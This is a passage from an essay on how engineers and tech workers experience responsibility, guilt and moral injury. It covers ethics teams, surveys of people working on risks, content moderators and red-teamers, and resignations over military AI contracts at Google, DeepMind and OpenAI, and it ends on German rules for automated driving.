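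The explanations also call for different remedies. For people who have stopped noticing, Gioia recommends training that interrupts a familiar routine at the point where they should stop and think. More authority would help such a person little, because Gioia himself already had the authority to recommend a recall. Someone who thinks preventing the harm is another person's job needs to be given that job and the time to do it. Someone without power needs the ability to stop the work.

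Many cases fit more than one explanation. NASA's engineers had grown used to O-ring damage over several years, and they were also powerless on the night before the Challenger launch. The developer with the garment-worker videos could not openly refuse the project, but her team had enough power to let it fail. Griffin's figures suggest that a lack of power is common but not the only explanation, since 20 of the 37 developers who answered could not intervene directly and 17 could.

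Interviews probably undercount the people who have stopped noticing possible harms. Asking a developer about harms draws attention to them. The developer then has to say who should deal with them, and "somebody else" is an easy answer. Gioia could describe his own blindness in 1973 only after it had ended. To find out what engineers notice unprompted, a researcher would have to watch them at work. Bennett (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the ethics of navigating ambiguity*, did some of this by observing a practitioner in an industry laboratory, as well as interviewing 23 others. Bennett found that people relied on intuition and rules of thumb to cope with uncertainty, under constraints that came partly from their workplace and partly from the wider system.

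The explanations may also matter for moral injury, although nobody has tested this inference on engineers. A person who has stopped noticing might feel nothing for years and then, like Gioia, look back with regret. A person who thinks the harm is someone else's job is protected while that belief lasts, but a relative's question about drones may be enough to end it. A person who sees the danger and can't stop it fits the definition of moral distress, and might also feel betrayed by whoever overruled them.

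### When dividing the work adds checks

Dividing the work can also prevent harm, because someone who did not design a system has less reason to defend it. According to *What's my role?* (2024), Thompson himself proposes additional oversight bodies and wants organisations to give conflicting responsibilities to different people. At a car company, the person who has to meet the launch date would not also decide whether the car is safe enough to launch.

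Ford's recall office and NASA's four reviews were checks of this kind, and both failed. How well such checks work depends largely on whether the people checking have information of their own. If four reviewers work independently and each has an even chance of catching a fault, all four will miss it only one time in 16. If they all rely on the same summary and it omits the fault, they will all miss it. NASA's reviews were closer to the second case. Its outside safety regulators were independent, but they inspected only occasionally and seldom heard about a problem unless NASA's engineers had already called it serious.

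A company's culture can also help. For *Tech Ethics, Organizational Values, and Ethical Work*, Maile, Brooks and colleagues (2025) interviewed 30 employees of five British technology businesses, who said their employers' values guided their conduct when colleagues lived by them. These accounts are a useful contrast to the gloomier interviews, but the researchers approached the companies through directors and personnel staff, and a firm with something to hide would probably have declined. The employees were also describing their own workplaces, and the study did not measure whether their products were safer.

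Widder and Nafus suggest several ways to repair a divided process. The most modest is to keep the modules but improve their documentation. Many developers already write a model card, a short document that describes an AI model's uses and flaws, but some companies treat it as a chore for contractors. Widder and Nafus would let each firm in the supply chain add what it learns. More ambitiously, customers would question their suppliers and put obligations into contracts. Most radically, developers would give up modules and build software slowly with the people it will affect, though this is hard to imagine for a car with parts from dozens of companies.

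Engineers can also make misuse harder even when they can't prevent it. One team that Widder and Nafus describe removed parts of its software that would have made it too easy to turn a face detection tool into one that identifies people. The team had stopped treating its lack of full control as a reason to do nothing, though a determined user could still have converted the tool.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* would divide responsibility according to what each party contributes, knows, controls and can prevent, but leave the main responsibility with the company that uses the system. These criteria are close to the questions Thompson wanted to ask about individuals. In Anna's case, the supplier would have to announce that its estimate had risen from 0.029 to 0.030, and her company would have to check whether any of its cars now took a different path.

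## Guilt and strain among people who do ethics and safety work

If distance and divided work make harm easier to overlook, one remedy is for a company to teach its engineers to look for moral problems and assign someone to follow them up. People who take on this work often feel worse, partly because they start to see problems they have no power to fix. None of the people described below set tradeoff weights between lives, so applying their experience to engineers who do is again an inference.

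### A city team takes on ethics

*Why do we do this?* (Rattay, Vakkuri and colleagues, 2025) studies a technology team in the government of a large, unnamed European city. The city had published a manifesto on responsible data use about five years earlier, and its ethics experts had built a workshop around it. In the workshop, a team first decides what its project is for and whom it serves. It then connects the project to the manifesto's values, scores itself on each one, lists the risks associated with the low scores and decides which to address first.

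One of the researchers worked alongside two teams for five weeks in 2023, and the project included 13 formal interviews and 30 team meetings. The paper focuses on the team that kept using the workshop, whose five core members are given pseudonyms. The researchers saw signs of moral distress, which they call moral stress. Its form depended on how far the problem was from the team.

Within the team, much of the responsibility fell on Nadine, a data scientist who had become the "ethics owner". She turned ideas from the workshops into entries on the team's to-do list, and nobody would work on an idea that wasn't on it. Writing the entries took moral judgment. When the team decided to consider users with more complicated access needs, for example, Nadine added on her own initiative that a designer should take part, because she worried that somebody would forget. She disliked her title and said,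 "It feels heavy." Her teammates were kind, reviewed one another's work and left room for debate, which Rattay and colleagues think relieved some of the stress.

The team had less support in dealing with the rest of the organisation. After the release of ChatGPT, other departments wanted to use AI, and senior managers asked for an internal version of the chatbot. The team kept asking who it was for. Paul, an AI specialist, wondered whether language models had become "a convenient hammer that makes every problem look like a nail". The city's lawyers could deal with projects that broke the rules, but the team also worried about projects that might satisfy every rule and still seem wrong. Johan, the project manager, expected such questions to end in "a sort of political choice" that a manager would have to sign off on. The workshops had taught the team to notice these problems but had not given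 it the authority to settle them, and Rattay and colleagues write that the resulting stress "has nowhere to go".

The team worried about how its work would affect residents. It had built a computer vision model to measure how much of each pavement a wheelchair user could use. The team then realised that the model could also detect badly parked bicycles and misplaced flowerpots, so the city might use it to fine people without making any pavement easier to use. "Should we even do this?" Paul asked himself afterwards. The team also worried that a route planner for people with limited mobility, by guiding them around obstacles, might take pressure off the departments that could remove those obstacles. The team could not rebuild the streets, but Eli, a junior analyst, started moving parked bicycles out of the way herself.

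The study looked closely at one committed team, and it can't show how much of the stress came from the workshops. The team had known the manifesto for about six months when the researcher arrived, and the study included no similar team that had never taken part. Deadlines and the excitement over AI would have been stressful anyway. The researchers didn't measure the stress or check whether it lasted, so the study doesn't show moral injury.

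They regard moral stress as a sign of growth rather than failure, and recommend debriefing sessions where people can admit to feeling inadequate. They also want managers to acknowledge the emotional strain and change the wider organisation. The second recommendation seems more important, because debriefing might make Nadine's role more bearable but wouldn't give her team any more say over the internal chatbot. People under moral stress may also cope by narrowing their view of what they are responsible for, a habit the workshops were supposed to break.

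Other interviews suggest that the city team's position is common. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes "ethical awareness without ethical agency" among engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. The engineers could name safeguards they wanted but felt unable to introduce them, and the lead researcher, Alessia Vlasceanu, said that raising concerns harmed them professionally. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) reports a similar problem among employees who promoted ethics inside technology companies. Because the companies relied on individuals instead of dependable procedures, the advocates took on the stress and career risk. One advocate, Dave, who had started his former company's AI ethics work, said that nobody there really acknowledged the stress it caused.

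### A survey of people who work on global risks

In June 2026 Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement organisation Clearer Thinking, described a survey of people who work on very large problems. He was speaking on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that might help solve such problems. The median respondent chose six psychological challenges from a list.

| Challenge | Share who reported it |
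|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Impostor syndrome, the fear of not being good enough for the job | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Depression or hopelessness | 29% |
| Fear of death, their own or other people's | 22% |

Fifty-two percent said such challenges at least moderately hurt their effectiveness or productivity, and 45 percent had considered cutting back or leaving. Very few appeared to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

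The respondents included people who worked on animal welfare and other causes, though these figures are sometimes cited as findings about AI safety workers. Clearer Thinking recruited through an open call on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who want to do as much good as they can, and also invited people in climate change and global health. Between 60 and 110 people answered, depending on the question. Rodriguez, who interviewed Greenberg, puts the sample at about 80. Even with a random sample of that size, the figure for guilt could easily be off by 11 percentage points in either direction. This sample was not random, because the call advertised a survey about psychological challenges, and people who had such challenges would have been more inclined to answer.

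Greenberg and Rodriguez mostly discussed guilt about resting or not doing enough, and nothing they reported suggests that respondents believed they had hurt anyone. One respondent wrote that because the need is effectively unlimited, "no amount of work registers as enough".

Rodriguez traced some of her guilt to a feeling that she might be one of the few people who could make a difference. A strong sense of being pivotal may protect victims, as the experiments with mice suggest, but it can also make people feel guilty about taking a weekend off. People who work on global risks may also overestimate their influence, as participants in those experiments did.

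Some respondents said their anxiety fell once they started working on the problem, and a couple complained that the survey had no option for saying the work had improved their mental health. The city team seems to have had the opposite experience. Perhaps these respondents were already worried and found a way to act, whereas the city team acquired new worries it could do little about.

### Are these just hard jobs?

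Some readers of the results objected that early-career academics report many of the same problems at broadly similar rates, including impostor feelings, anxiety and thoughts of leaving. Both groups contain ambitious people who work long hours, compete for status and find it hard to stop. If the comparison holds, ordinary working conditions, rather than the importance of the work, might explain much of the strain.

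The reply was that academia is a poor comparison because it is known for low pay, insecure contracts and too many candidates for each post. AI safety is better funded, so if its workers are equally strained, the cause must be something else. But many people enter the field through fellowships that last a few months, after which they have to apply for another position. They may be paid better than young academics, but their jobs can be even less secure.

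Burnout is also common among technology workers in general. *How tech workers are feeling in 2026* (Segal and Rachitsky, 2026) found that 55.7 percent of respondents were at least moderately burned out, up from 44.7 percent a year earlier. The closest figure in Greenberg's survey is the 59 percent who reported some experience of burnout, which is a lower threshold. Segal and Rachitsky published their survey in a newsletter about technology products and careers, so their sample is hardly representative either. Burnout was more closely related to the quality of people's managers than to anything else in the survey, which again points to ordinary working conditions.

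The objection is persuasive for burnout but less so for guilt, because Segal and Rachitsky do not report a comparable figure for guilt. A fairer test would compare people who work on dangerous systems with people who work on harmless ones under similar contracts, hours and managers. If those working on dangerous systems reported more guilt but no more burnout, the nature of the work would be a likely cause of the added guilt.

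### Employees who did what they thought was wrong

Guilt about harm is much more prominent in *It's Business* (Nielsen, Agate and colleagues, 2024), which is based on interviews with 12 women and four men who believed they had suffered moral injury while working for a profit-making company. Most described being asked to do something that violated their values. They usually experienced a steady series of small violations rather than one terrible event, and the experience had lasted 4.3 years on average.

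A woman who worked in private education described "constant guilt" about having to meet recruitment targets by signing up families she knew could not afford the fees. A human resources specialist said managers had asked for changes to applicants' pass marks so that they could reject people who had qualified. Employees who protested often failed to change anything, and one manager dismissed an objection by saying "that's business".

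A man who had worked in architecture described something close to an explicit life-and-death tradeoff. He said that during the 2020 lockdown, his company's senior managers compared the cost of possible corporate manslaughter with the cost of letting staff work from home. He said they decided the company would still make a profit after a small number of deaths, and told everyone to come in. If his account is accurate, these managers weighed deaths against profit, which many readers of the Ford memo wrongly accused Ford of doing.

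He also said that "the guilt about the decisions" got to him most, though Nielsen and colleagues don't make clear whether he meant this decision. That matters because he may have been one of the people the policy endangered rather than one of those who chose it. He started a business in the evenings to prove to himself that he "wasn't a terrible person", and still had anxious dreams about his old boss after he left.

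Nielsen and colleagues think that moral injury comes from a threat to people's belief that they are good. This is close to the shift from guilt to shame in Litz and colleagues' model. To defend that belief, some interviewees did unpaid work for good causes, and others secretly worked around their orders. One lawyer mentally separated herself from "Deborah the lawyer", whose opinions about right and wrong nobody wanted. The researchers conclude that such efforts gave some relief but did not prevent lasting harm. All but two of the 16 interviewees had left their jobs.

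That conclusion doesn't apply to everyone who tries these methods. The researchers advertised for people who already considered themselves morally injured, so anyone who had coped successfully had no reason to volunteer. They also didn't use a moral injury scale. The interviews show that office workers can describe guilt and shame that last for years even when no one has died, but they don't show how often this happens.

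### Harm that others chose not to prevent

Trust and safety staff at technology companies deal with threats, fraud, abuse and other dangers to users. In *Examining Moral Injury in the Trust and Safety Profession*, Skeadas, Louie and Roberts (2026) argue that moral injury is a recurring condition in this work. They think it often begins when staff see a harm that the company could reduce but gives low priority. Layoffs can make this worse, because people who lose their jobs may expect the protections they built to weaken or disappear. Employees may also be praised or promoted for work they privately think falls short of what is right.

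The explanation is plausible and fits Shay's idea of betrayal by someone in authority. But the article is an opinion piece with no new data, and it calls for more research. It also states that at least half of combat veterans show signs of moral injury, which is far above the rates of probable moral injury in the Swedish and American surveys. "Signs" may include mild symptoms, or mere exposure to a troubling event. If the comparison with veterans uses such a loose measure, it can't establish that trust and safety staff often suffer moral injury.

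Skeadas and colleagues extend the argument to content moderators, who review what users post, and data labelers, who sort examples for training AI. Kenyan workers at the outsourcing company Sama reviewed violent and sexual material for Meta and OpenAI, some for as little as a couple of dollars an hour. Dozens later sued their employers, citing PTSD, depression and anxiety. Their distress may have been partly moral, but the material itself could account for much of it.

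Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, distinguish content moderators, who mainly view harmful material made by others, from red-teamers, who help produce it. Red-teamers test an AI system by trying to make it misbehave, and may have to write like a white supremacist to find out whether the system will join in. They have reported guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts, even though they know they are talking to a machine and that the purpose is to make it safer.

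Pendse and colleagues support the idea with a virtual-reality version of Milgram's experiment. Participants gave shocks to a computer-generated learner and showed physical signs of stress although they knew she wasn't real. The reaction was weaker but still present when she communicated only by text. An engineer who runs simulated crashes might therefore feel something for the simulated pedestrians. But stress during an experiment is very different from a lasting injury. Pendse and colleagues also acknowledge that red-teamers in a study by the AI company Anthropic felt positively about their tasks.

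*AURA* (2024), a study of people who handle harmful content to make AI safer, recommends individual support along with better tools, recruitment and retention. It also urges organisations to promote that support at every level, including among their leaders. These measures would suit someone troubled by what they have seen, but would do less for a trust and safety employee who complains that the company ignored a preventable harm.

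### Whose guilt is most like Anna's

These groups report at least four different feelings, and a survey that asks only about "guilt" or "distress" can easily mix them up.

| Feeling | The thought behind it | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt over harm caused | "I did this to them" | The woman who signed up families for fees they couldn't afford |
| Guilt over harm not prevented | "I should have stopped it" | Trust and safety staff; people who feel they never do enough about global risks |
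| Distress from harmful material | "I keep seeing it" | Content moderators |
| Fear of catastrophe | "This could kill all of us" | Some people who work on existential risks |

Red-teamers fall between the first and third, because they help to create disturbing material but may not have harmed anyone.

Before any crash, an engineer who sets a tradeoff weight is most like Nadine. Both have to make a vague principle definite enough for other people to use, and neither can be sure they have done it well. Anna, the engineer from the worked example, might lie awake over whether 0.25 is the right ratio, but she has no particular death to feel guilty about.

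After the crash, Anna would feel something closest to guilt over harm caused, because the car did what she specified. An engineer who knew that the vision system missed people in yellow raincoats and never reported it would be more likely to feel guilt over harm not prevented. Anyone who had to watch the crash footage repeatedly might also feel the kind of distress that moderators do. Fear of catastrophe has little to do with either engineer's case. Greenberg's respondents mostly seem to have meant guilt over not doing enough, so his 56 percent figure can't be used to estimate how many engineers would feel as Anna does.

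Even the business employees differ from Anna. They generally thought they were doing wrong at the time, often under pressure from a manager, whereas Anna thought her ratio would save lives and may still think so. Greenberg suggests that people who feel guilty ask whether they have really violated a moral standard. That may help someone who feels guilty about taking a holiday, but Anna could honestly answer that she had not and still feel the agent-regret of Williams's lorry driver.

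Anna also has fewer ways to put things right, since she can do nothing more for the man her car killed. The woman in private education could spare some families further costs. She eventually began telling parents to cancel their direct debits, at the risk of being fired, because the company could not restart the payments without a signed form.

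## When engineers refuse, and what follows

Many engineers have doubts about a project and work on it anyway. To refuse, they have to notice a problem, feel partly responsible for it, believe that objecting could achieve something, and be able to bear the consequences. If only half of those who reached each of the four steps got past it, one engineer in 16 would refuse.

### From concern to refusal

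The most detailed evidence on these steps comes from Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*. In 2022 they surveyed 115 software engineers about ethical concerns with systems they had worked on or turned down, and interviewed 21 of them. People took part because they had such concerns, so the survey shows what engineers do about their concerns but not how common those concerns are.

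Military use was the most frequent worry, raised by seventeen people. Five of them had worked on navigation software for autonomous drones, and most of the seventeen feared that their work would injure or kill someone. One respondent mentioned the safety of automated vehicles. None of the concerns in the paper is about how a system should weigh one life against another.

Interviewees disagreed about the limits of their responsibility. One thought developers had a special duty to be "sticks in the mud about ethics" because they could always find another job. Another said that software quality was the core of ethics for a developer, which implies that someone could write excellent code for a weapon with a clear conscience.

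Whether people believed they could act depended largely on the size of the change they wanted. An engineer who reported an error in safety simulations for construction cranes got a prompt investigation because several cranes had recently been in serious accidents. But when the same engineer noticed that rounding map coordinates would wrongly deny some homeowners insurance, and suggested that the software answer "maybe" for properties near a boundary, the client said she didn't care and his manager threatened to fire him. Another interviewee, who worked for a payday lender, never raised his concern because he would in effect have been asking the founders to close the business. Similarly, an engineer who dislikes a tradeoff weight can propose another number, but has hardly anyone to approach with the objection that no company should sell such a car.

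The personal risks of objecting stopped many of the rest. Participants mentioned children, medical conditions and debts. One explained that Indian engineers on American work visas may have to leave the country if they lose their jobs and don't quickly find new ones. Friendly bosses also made objecting harder, and one interviewee found it easier to disagree with a manager he knew only through remote work.

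Objecting also harmed the objectors' health. One man spent weeks in bed with depression after his complaint failed. The engineer who had raised the crane and insurance problems left several jobs over ethical concerns, and once vomited in the car park before going in to work. Widder and colleagues did not measure moral injury, but their interviews suggest that people can be harmed by refusing as well as by complying. Ethics and safety work similarly strains the people who do it.

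### What refusal looks like

Resignation was usually a last resort. The survey and interviews include several milder responses, with mixed results:

| Response | Case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Practical argument | A researcher who feared surveillance told managers that the team lacked the staff to build facial identification | The project switched to checking whether two pictures show the same person |
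| Reassignment | A senior developer moved to another project | The original project continued |
| Ultimatum | An engineer refused to rush out a hospital software update that he thought endangered patients | Managers reconsidered whether they needed the update |
| Declining a contract | A developer turned the work down | The company hired someone else |
| Resignation | A contractor left a consulting project | He later heard that the client had cancelled it |

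The hospital engineer came closest to refusing a life-and-death tradeoff, though he saw the tradeoff as one between patients and "a pile of money". That is a taboo tradeoff in Tetlock's sense, and easy to condemn. An engineer who objects to a ratio between passengers and pedestrians can't make such a simple case, because the alternative puts other people at risk.

Some people refused without telling anyone. One respondent deliberately wrote a poor tool for getting past spam filters, and the developer who had declined a contract later thought it might have been more ethical to accept it and do the job badly. Deliberately poor work does little damage in a spam tool but could kill someone in a car's planner, so an engineer who disagrees with the planner's weights has good reason to object openly or leave.

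Older surveys of AI professionals included direct questions about military work. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found that machine learning researchers overwhelmingly opposed colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons, but were less opposed to other military uses, particularly logistics. These surveys relied on the assumption that people would know what they were building. The 2026 military contracts concern general-purpose models, whose developers may never learn whether a model was used to plan a delivery or choose a target.

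### Google from 2018 to 2026

Google's staff have protested against both kinds of work. In 2018 the company was helping with Project Maven, which then used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Thousands of employees signed a petition and several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company removed the pledge about weapons from its public principles in February 2025. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven (and who shares the reporter's surname), said Google had also closed many of the mailing lists that staff could use to organise.

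In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Under the agreement, the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon. One of them added that Google would have to remove technical safeguards that blocked a lawful use. About 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, later rising to around 1,000. The organisers said "Maven is not over", according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Google told its staff it "proudly" works with the military.

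Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried for months to prevent the agreement. His account, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), begins in January, when Department of Homeland Security officers shot and killed Renée Good and Alex Pretti. Turner discovered that Google sold cloud services to agencies in that department and started a campaign to end the sales. He soon turned to the Pentagon negotiations.

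Turner reasoned that Google would hardly notice if 100 ordinary engineers resigned, but might listen to ten who would be hard to replace, or even one. He collected about 250 signatures on a petition asking Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, to oppose an unrestricted deal. Dean publicly supported a lawsuit by Anthropic, a rival AI company that had refused the Pentagon's terms. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract limits. It would have ruled out targeting without human control but allowed missile defence, and set up a review body. Google would have had to disclose any override of that body in a yearly report to its AI staff.

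Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. Turner says he never received an assessment, and he left after Google signed. He criticises several colleagues by name, and they may remember these events differently. Dean left Google in August, and Turner acknowledges that no public information connects that departure to the Pentagon.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned from DeepMind on 20 October 2026. She had been using AI to route electricity more efficiently, which she now calls "building the nice face of the devil". Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, describes her opposition to Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract that Google and Amazon signed with Israel in 2021. Liguori followed the war in Gaza during her maternity leave and came to believe that Google was complicit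 in genocide. When she returned in August 2025, she wrote to her teammates asking to discuss Nimbus at a meeting, but a senior manager refused. She kept trying to persuade people until the Pentagon deal, and the next day she stopped working by taking sick leave and holiday, according to Biddle (2026) in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*.

Google has said that Nimbus is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work related to weapons or intelligence. More generally, the company says it reviews public-sector contracts through a consistent process, follows its AI principles, lets employees raise concerns safely and forbids retaliation, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the BBC's interviews with DeepMind staff. But Liguori told the BBC that people at Google were afraid for their careers.

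### Whether distance held them back

Turner and Liguori objected even though neither worked on a weapon and both were far from the people they worried about. This suggests that distance does not reliably dull concern.

Turner and Liguori had both seen victims, however. Turner's essay includes photographs of Good and Pretti moments before their deaths, and Liguori wrote to colleagues about watching snipers target children. In that respect they resemble drone crews, who see what happens from far away. News coverage may have affected them the way seeing a burned-out Pinto affected Gioia. An engineer who sets a car's tradeoff weights rarely sees anything comparable, because most road deaths get little attention.

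Some people also objected that they couldn't check what their work was used for. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that "the things I've pushed to improve" might now help to harm people without enough oversight. Andreas Kirsch, who resigned from DeepMind earlier in October, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no veto over the Pentagon's use of its AI and to know little about it. Bandura would expect such ignorance to make moral disengagement easier, but these people resented it, and Turner argued that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility."

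Distance from the victims may still affect engineers. Those who never thought about the victims don't write resignation letters, so the public cases don't show how many such engineers there are.

### What they objected to

Turner first objected to a customer, the Department of Homeland Security. His later campaign was mainly about the lack of limits on use, since his proposal would have let Google keep selling to the military. Kirsch's complaint was also about control. Liguori objected to military customers in the United States and Israel, but she went further in her resignation letter, writing that she no longer believed "our technology will have a net positive impact on society". A contract with better limits might have kept Turner at Google, but it probably wouldn't have kept Liguori.

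None of them is known to have objected to a specific tradeoff, such as the number of civilian deaths an officer may accept for one target. They could hardly have, because a company that sells a general-purpose model doesn't set that number and may never see it. The closest example is a hypothetical refusal by the Basel programmer, who would not program a dilemma without clear guidance.

These resignations are therefore weak evidence of what an engineer like Anna would do. She knows her ratio and can change it, so she has less reason to feel deceived and more reason to feel responsible.

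### The cost of speaking

Liguori was prepared for Google to fire her but was much more afraid of being sued. She had signed a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that after staff challenged the clause, Google said it would ease the terms for new employees. According to Breese, an executive also told British staff in November that Google would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticised the company. That is a real concession, but deleting the clause would reassure people more.

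A dispute at OpenAI shows that careers are at risk too. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the decision was unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. The three reject that explanation and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak told the Associated Press that the company objected to the manner of communication with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was part of the job.

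Outsiders can't tell which account is right. But colleagues who are unsure when a legitimate warning becomes a breach of policy may keep quiet even about concerns that policy allows them to raise. The three researchers said they feared this was already happening.

### The case for leaving

The simplest reason to leave is to stop contributing to something wrong. Some of the people Widder and colleagues interviewed felt less culpable after resigning, even when they expected the work to go on. Leaving can also free people to speak, if their contracts allow it.

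Ellen, in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, gives further reasons against doing safety research at the leading AI companies. Safety researchers make a company look responsible, which helps it recruit staff and influence politicians. Managers can move them to commercial work they never agreed to do. Long hours among well-paid colleagues may also distort their judgment. Ellen argues that the decision shouldn't be left purely to individuals, because if a whole community stopped endorsing these jobs, its members would be more willing to restrict the companies.

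Dean, Hassabis and other senior staff pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner also argues that if people who make such pledges stay after their company sells unrestricted AI to a military that wants those weapons, nobody will take their next pledge seriously. This argument is strongest for people whose departure would be noticed, and weaker for a junior coder who never made a pledge and has little credibility to lose.

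### The case for staying

Someone else will usually fill the job. A commenter who disagreed with Ellen argued that a replacement would probably care less about safety, and that an organisation's beliefs depend on who works there. They also thought concerned people might do more good in ordinary engineering jobs than in safety teams, because they would see more of what the company was building and colleagues would find their worries harder to dismiss. A staff member of 80,000 Hours also disagreed with Ellen, saying a job at one of these companies could be the best step for some readers, even outside safety work.

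Invented numbers show how quickly departures can change a team. Suppose 30 people in a team of 100 object to a project. Fifteen of them resign, and the company hires 15 replacements, 10 percent of whom would object. On average the team then has:

- 15 objectors who stayed
- 1.5 objectors among the new staff (15 × 0.10)
- 16.5 objectors in all

If half the objectors left in another wave, their number would fall to about nine. The replacements might also include fewer objectors than before, because people who disapprove of the project have read about the resignations and applied elsewhere.

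The loss matters most when the company gives individuals the power to stop something. Suppose a launch needs eight signatures and each signatory has a 30 percent chance of being an objector. The chance that at least one is an objector is 94 percent (1 − 0.7⁸). If the 30 percent falls to 16.5 percent, that chance drops to 76 percent. When a launch needs only one lenient reviewer's approval, the company can find that reviewer whether or not objectors leave, so an objector who stays protects fewer people.

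The example assumes that those who stay will object when it matters, but they may not, because they have mortgages and get used to the work. One of Widder and colleagues' interviewees recommended changing a company by rising into its leadership, but admitted that getting there would mean compromising one's ideals "quite heavily". Turner saw no sign that concerned senior staff had won any binding limit in the Pentagon agreement. They may have prevented something worse, although he found the terms about as weak as he could imagine. He also mentions that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an internal ethics review. That review could only have worked if some of the people running it were willing to say no.

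### What protest has changed

Departures might be worth the loss if they change what a company does. Maven is the best-known success, and Google also dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion military contract that year. In *The implicated scientist*, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) credit a staff campaign with helping to make Microsoft reduce its ties with the Israeli military. After OpenAI signed its own Pentagon agreement in early 2026, employees and customers protested, and its chief executive apologised for a "sloppy" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. The company's head of robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned in March. According to Michigan Public, OpenAI told NPR that the agreement already ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

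Protest can also have delayed effects. During negotiations with Google in March 2026, some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on the company, according to a New York Times report that Turner quotes. Google's staff had made it abandon Maven in 2018, and the officials worried that it might back out again. Google still signed an agreement with the Pentagon.

Recent successes are rarer. In *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, Abdalla (2025) found 153 actions by Google and Microsoft workers in American newspapers up to March 2025, of which 22 concerned Palestine or war. Most were moderate. Leaks to the press and quiet internal protests, such as petitions, each made up about a fifth. Abdalla thinks protest has become less effective partly because companies retaliate more and sign contracts that they can't cancel under pressure from staff. The terms of Nimbus,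 for example, forbid Google and Amazon to shut down the service or deny it to particular Israeli agencies. However, the count includes only actions that newspapers covered, and they may have ignored small victories.

The companies' situation had also changed since 2018, when Google could let a contract expire at little risk. By April 2026 OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms, and the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that the department named eight companies in its announcement on 1 May. Objectors at any one of them could expect the work to go to the other seven.

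Changing a contract also doesn't necessarily save lives. Maven continued without Google and later supported thousands of American strikes in Iran. The 2018 protest kept Google's engineers out of that work for some years, which mattered to their consciences, but it is unclear whether the protest saved anyone.

There is better evidence for collective pressure than for individual resignations. No public case shows one engineer's departure ending a military contract, although the case of the consulting client who cancelled a project suggests that it can happen on a small scale. The case for staying is strongest when an engineer can still influence the decision. If Anna resigned, she could no longer argue for a different ratio, ask for an independent review or refuse to sign the launch approval. An engineer who improves a general-purpose model and can't find out what the customer does with it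 gives up much less influence by leaving.

### Who can afford to refuse

People who can manage without the job are more likely to resign publicly. Widder and colleagues' participants said it was easier to act when they had savings, no dependants or parents who would help. One was able to object because he had just received life insurance money after his father's death. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia make a similar point about universities, where a professor can turn down military funding more safely than a doctoral student on a visa. A director who left Google over its military contracts in June 2026 was presumably in a better position to leave than most of the people who stayed (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*).

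Employers can easily misread a lack of resignations. Engineers who stay on a project may be content, or they may have doubts but need the pay. One of Widder and colleagues' respondents had worked at a company that let anyone decline military work without giving a reason. Such a rule would make refusing easier and let managers see how many people object, though a junior engineer might still worry about being the only one to use it.

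## Whether outside rules and committees relieve the engineer

Seventeen of the 24 Swiss experts in the Basel interviews wanted an ethical framework from outside. Such a framework could help Anna, the invented engineer, in three ways that are easy to confuse. It could make her ratio legitimate, because people with the authority to set it had done so. It could leave her no choice to worry about. Or it could hide who chose, because she, her managers and the regulator could all point to the rule.

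A rule can make a choice legitimate, remove the engineer's discretion, or hide who chose, but it need not do all three. If a parliament debated the ratio and fixed it at 0.25, the choice would be legitimate and Anna would have no discretion. If her company copied a default value from a supplier's manual, she would have no discretion either, but nobody with authority would have chosen the value. Legitimacy is a good reason for her to feel less guilty. Lack of discretion is a weaker reason, since she could still refuse the work. Not knowing who chose the value is not a reason, though it may feel like one.

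### What German law settles

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed the 14-member Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving under Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge. The members included law professors, a bishop, a Daimler board member, Volkswagen's head of research and the heads of a motorists' club and a consumer federation. Nobody came from an organisation for pedestrians or cyclists. The commission published 20 rules in 2017.

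Some outside rules take a choice away from the engineer. They require a car to accept damage to property or animals if that prevents injury to people, and they forbid it to distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution in an unavoidable accident. An engineer who follows these rules does not have to decide whether a child should count for more than a pensioner.

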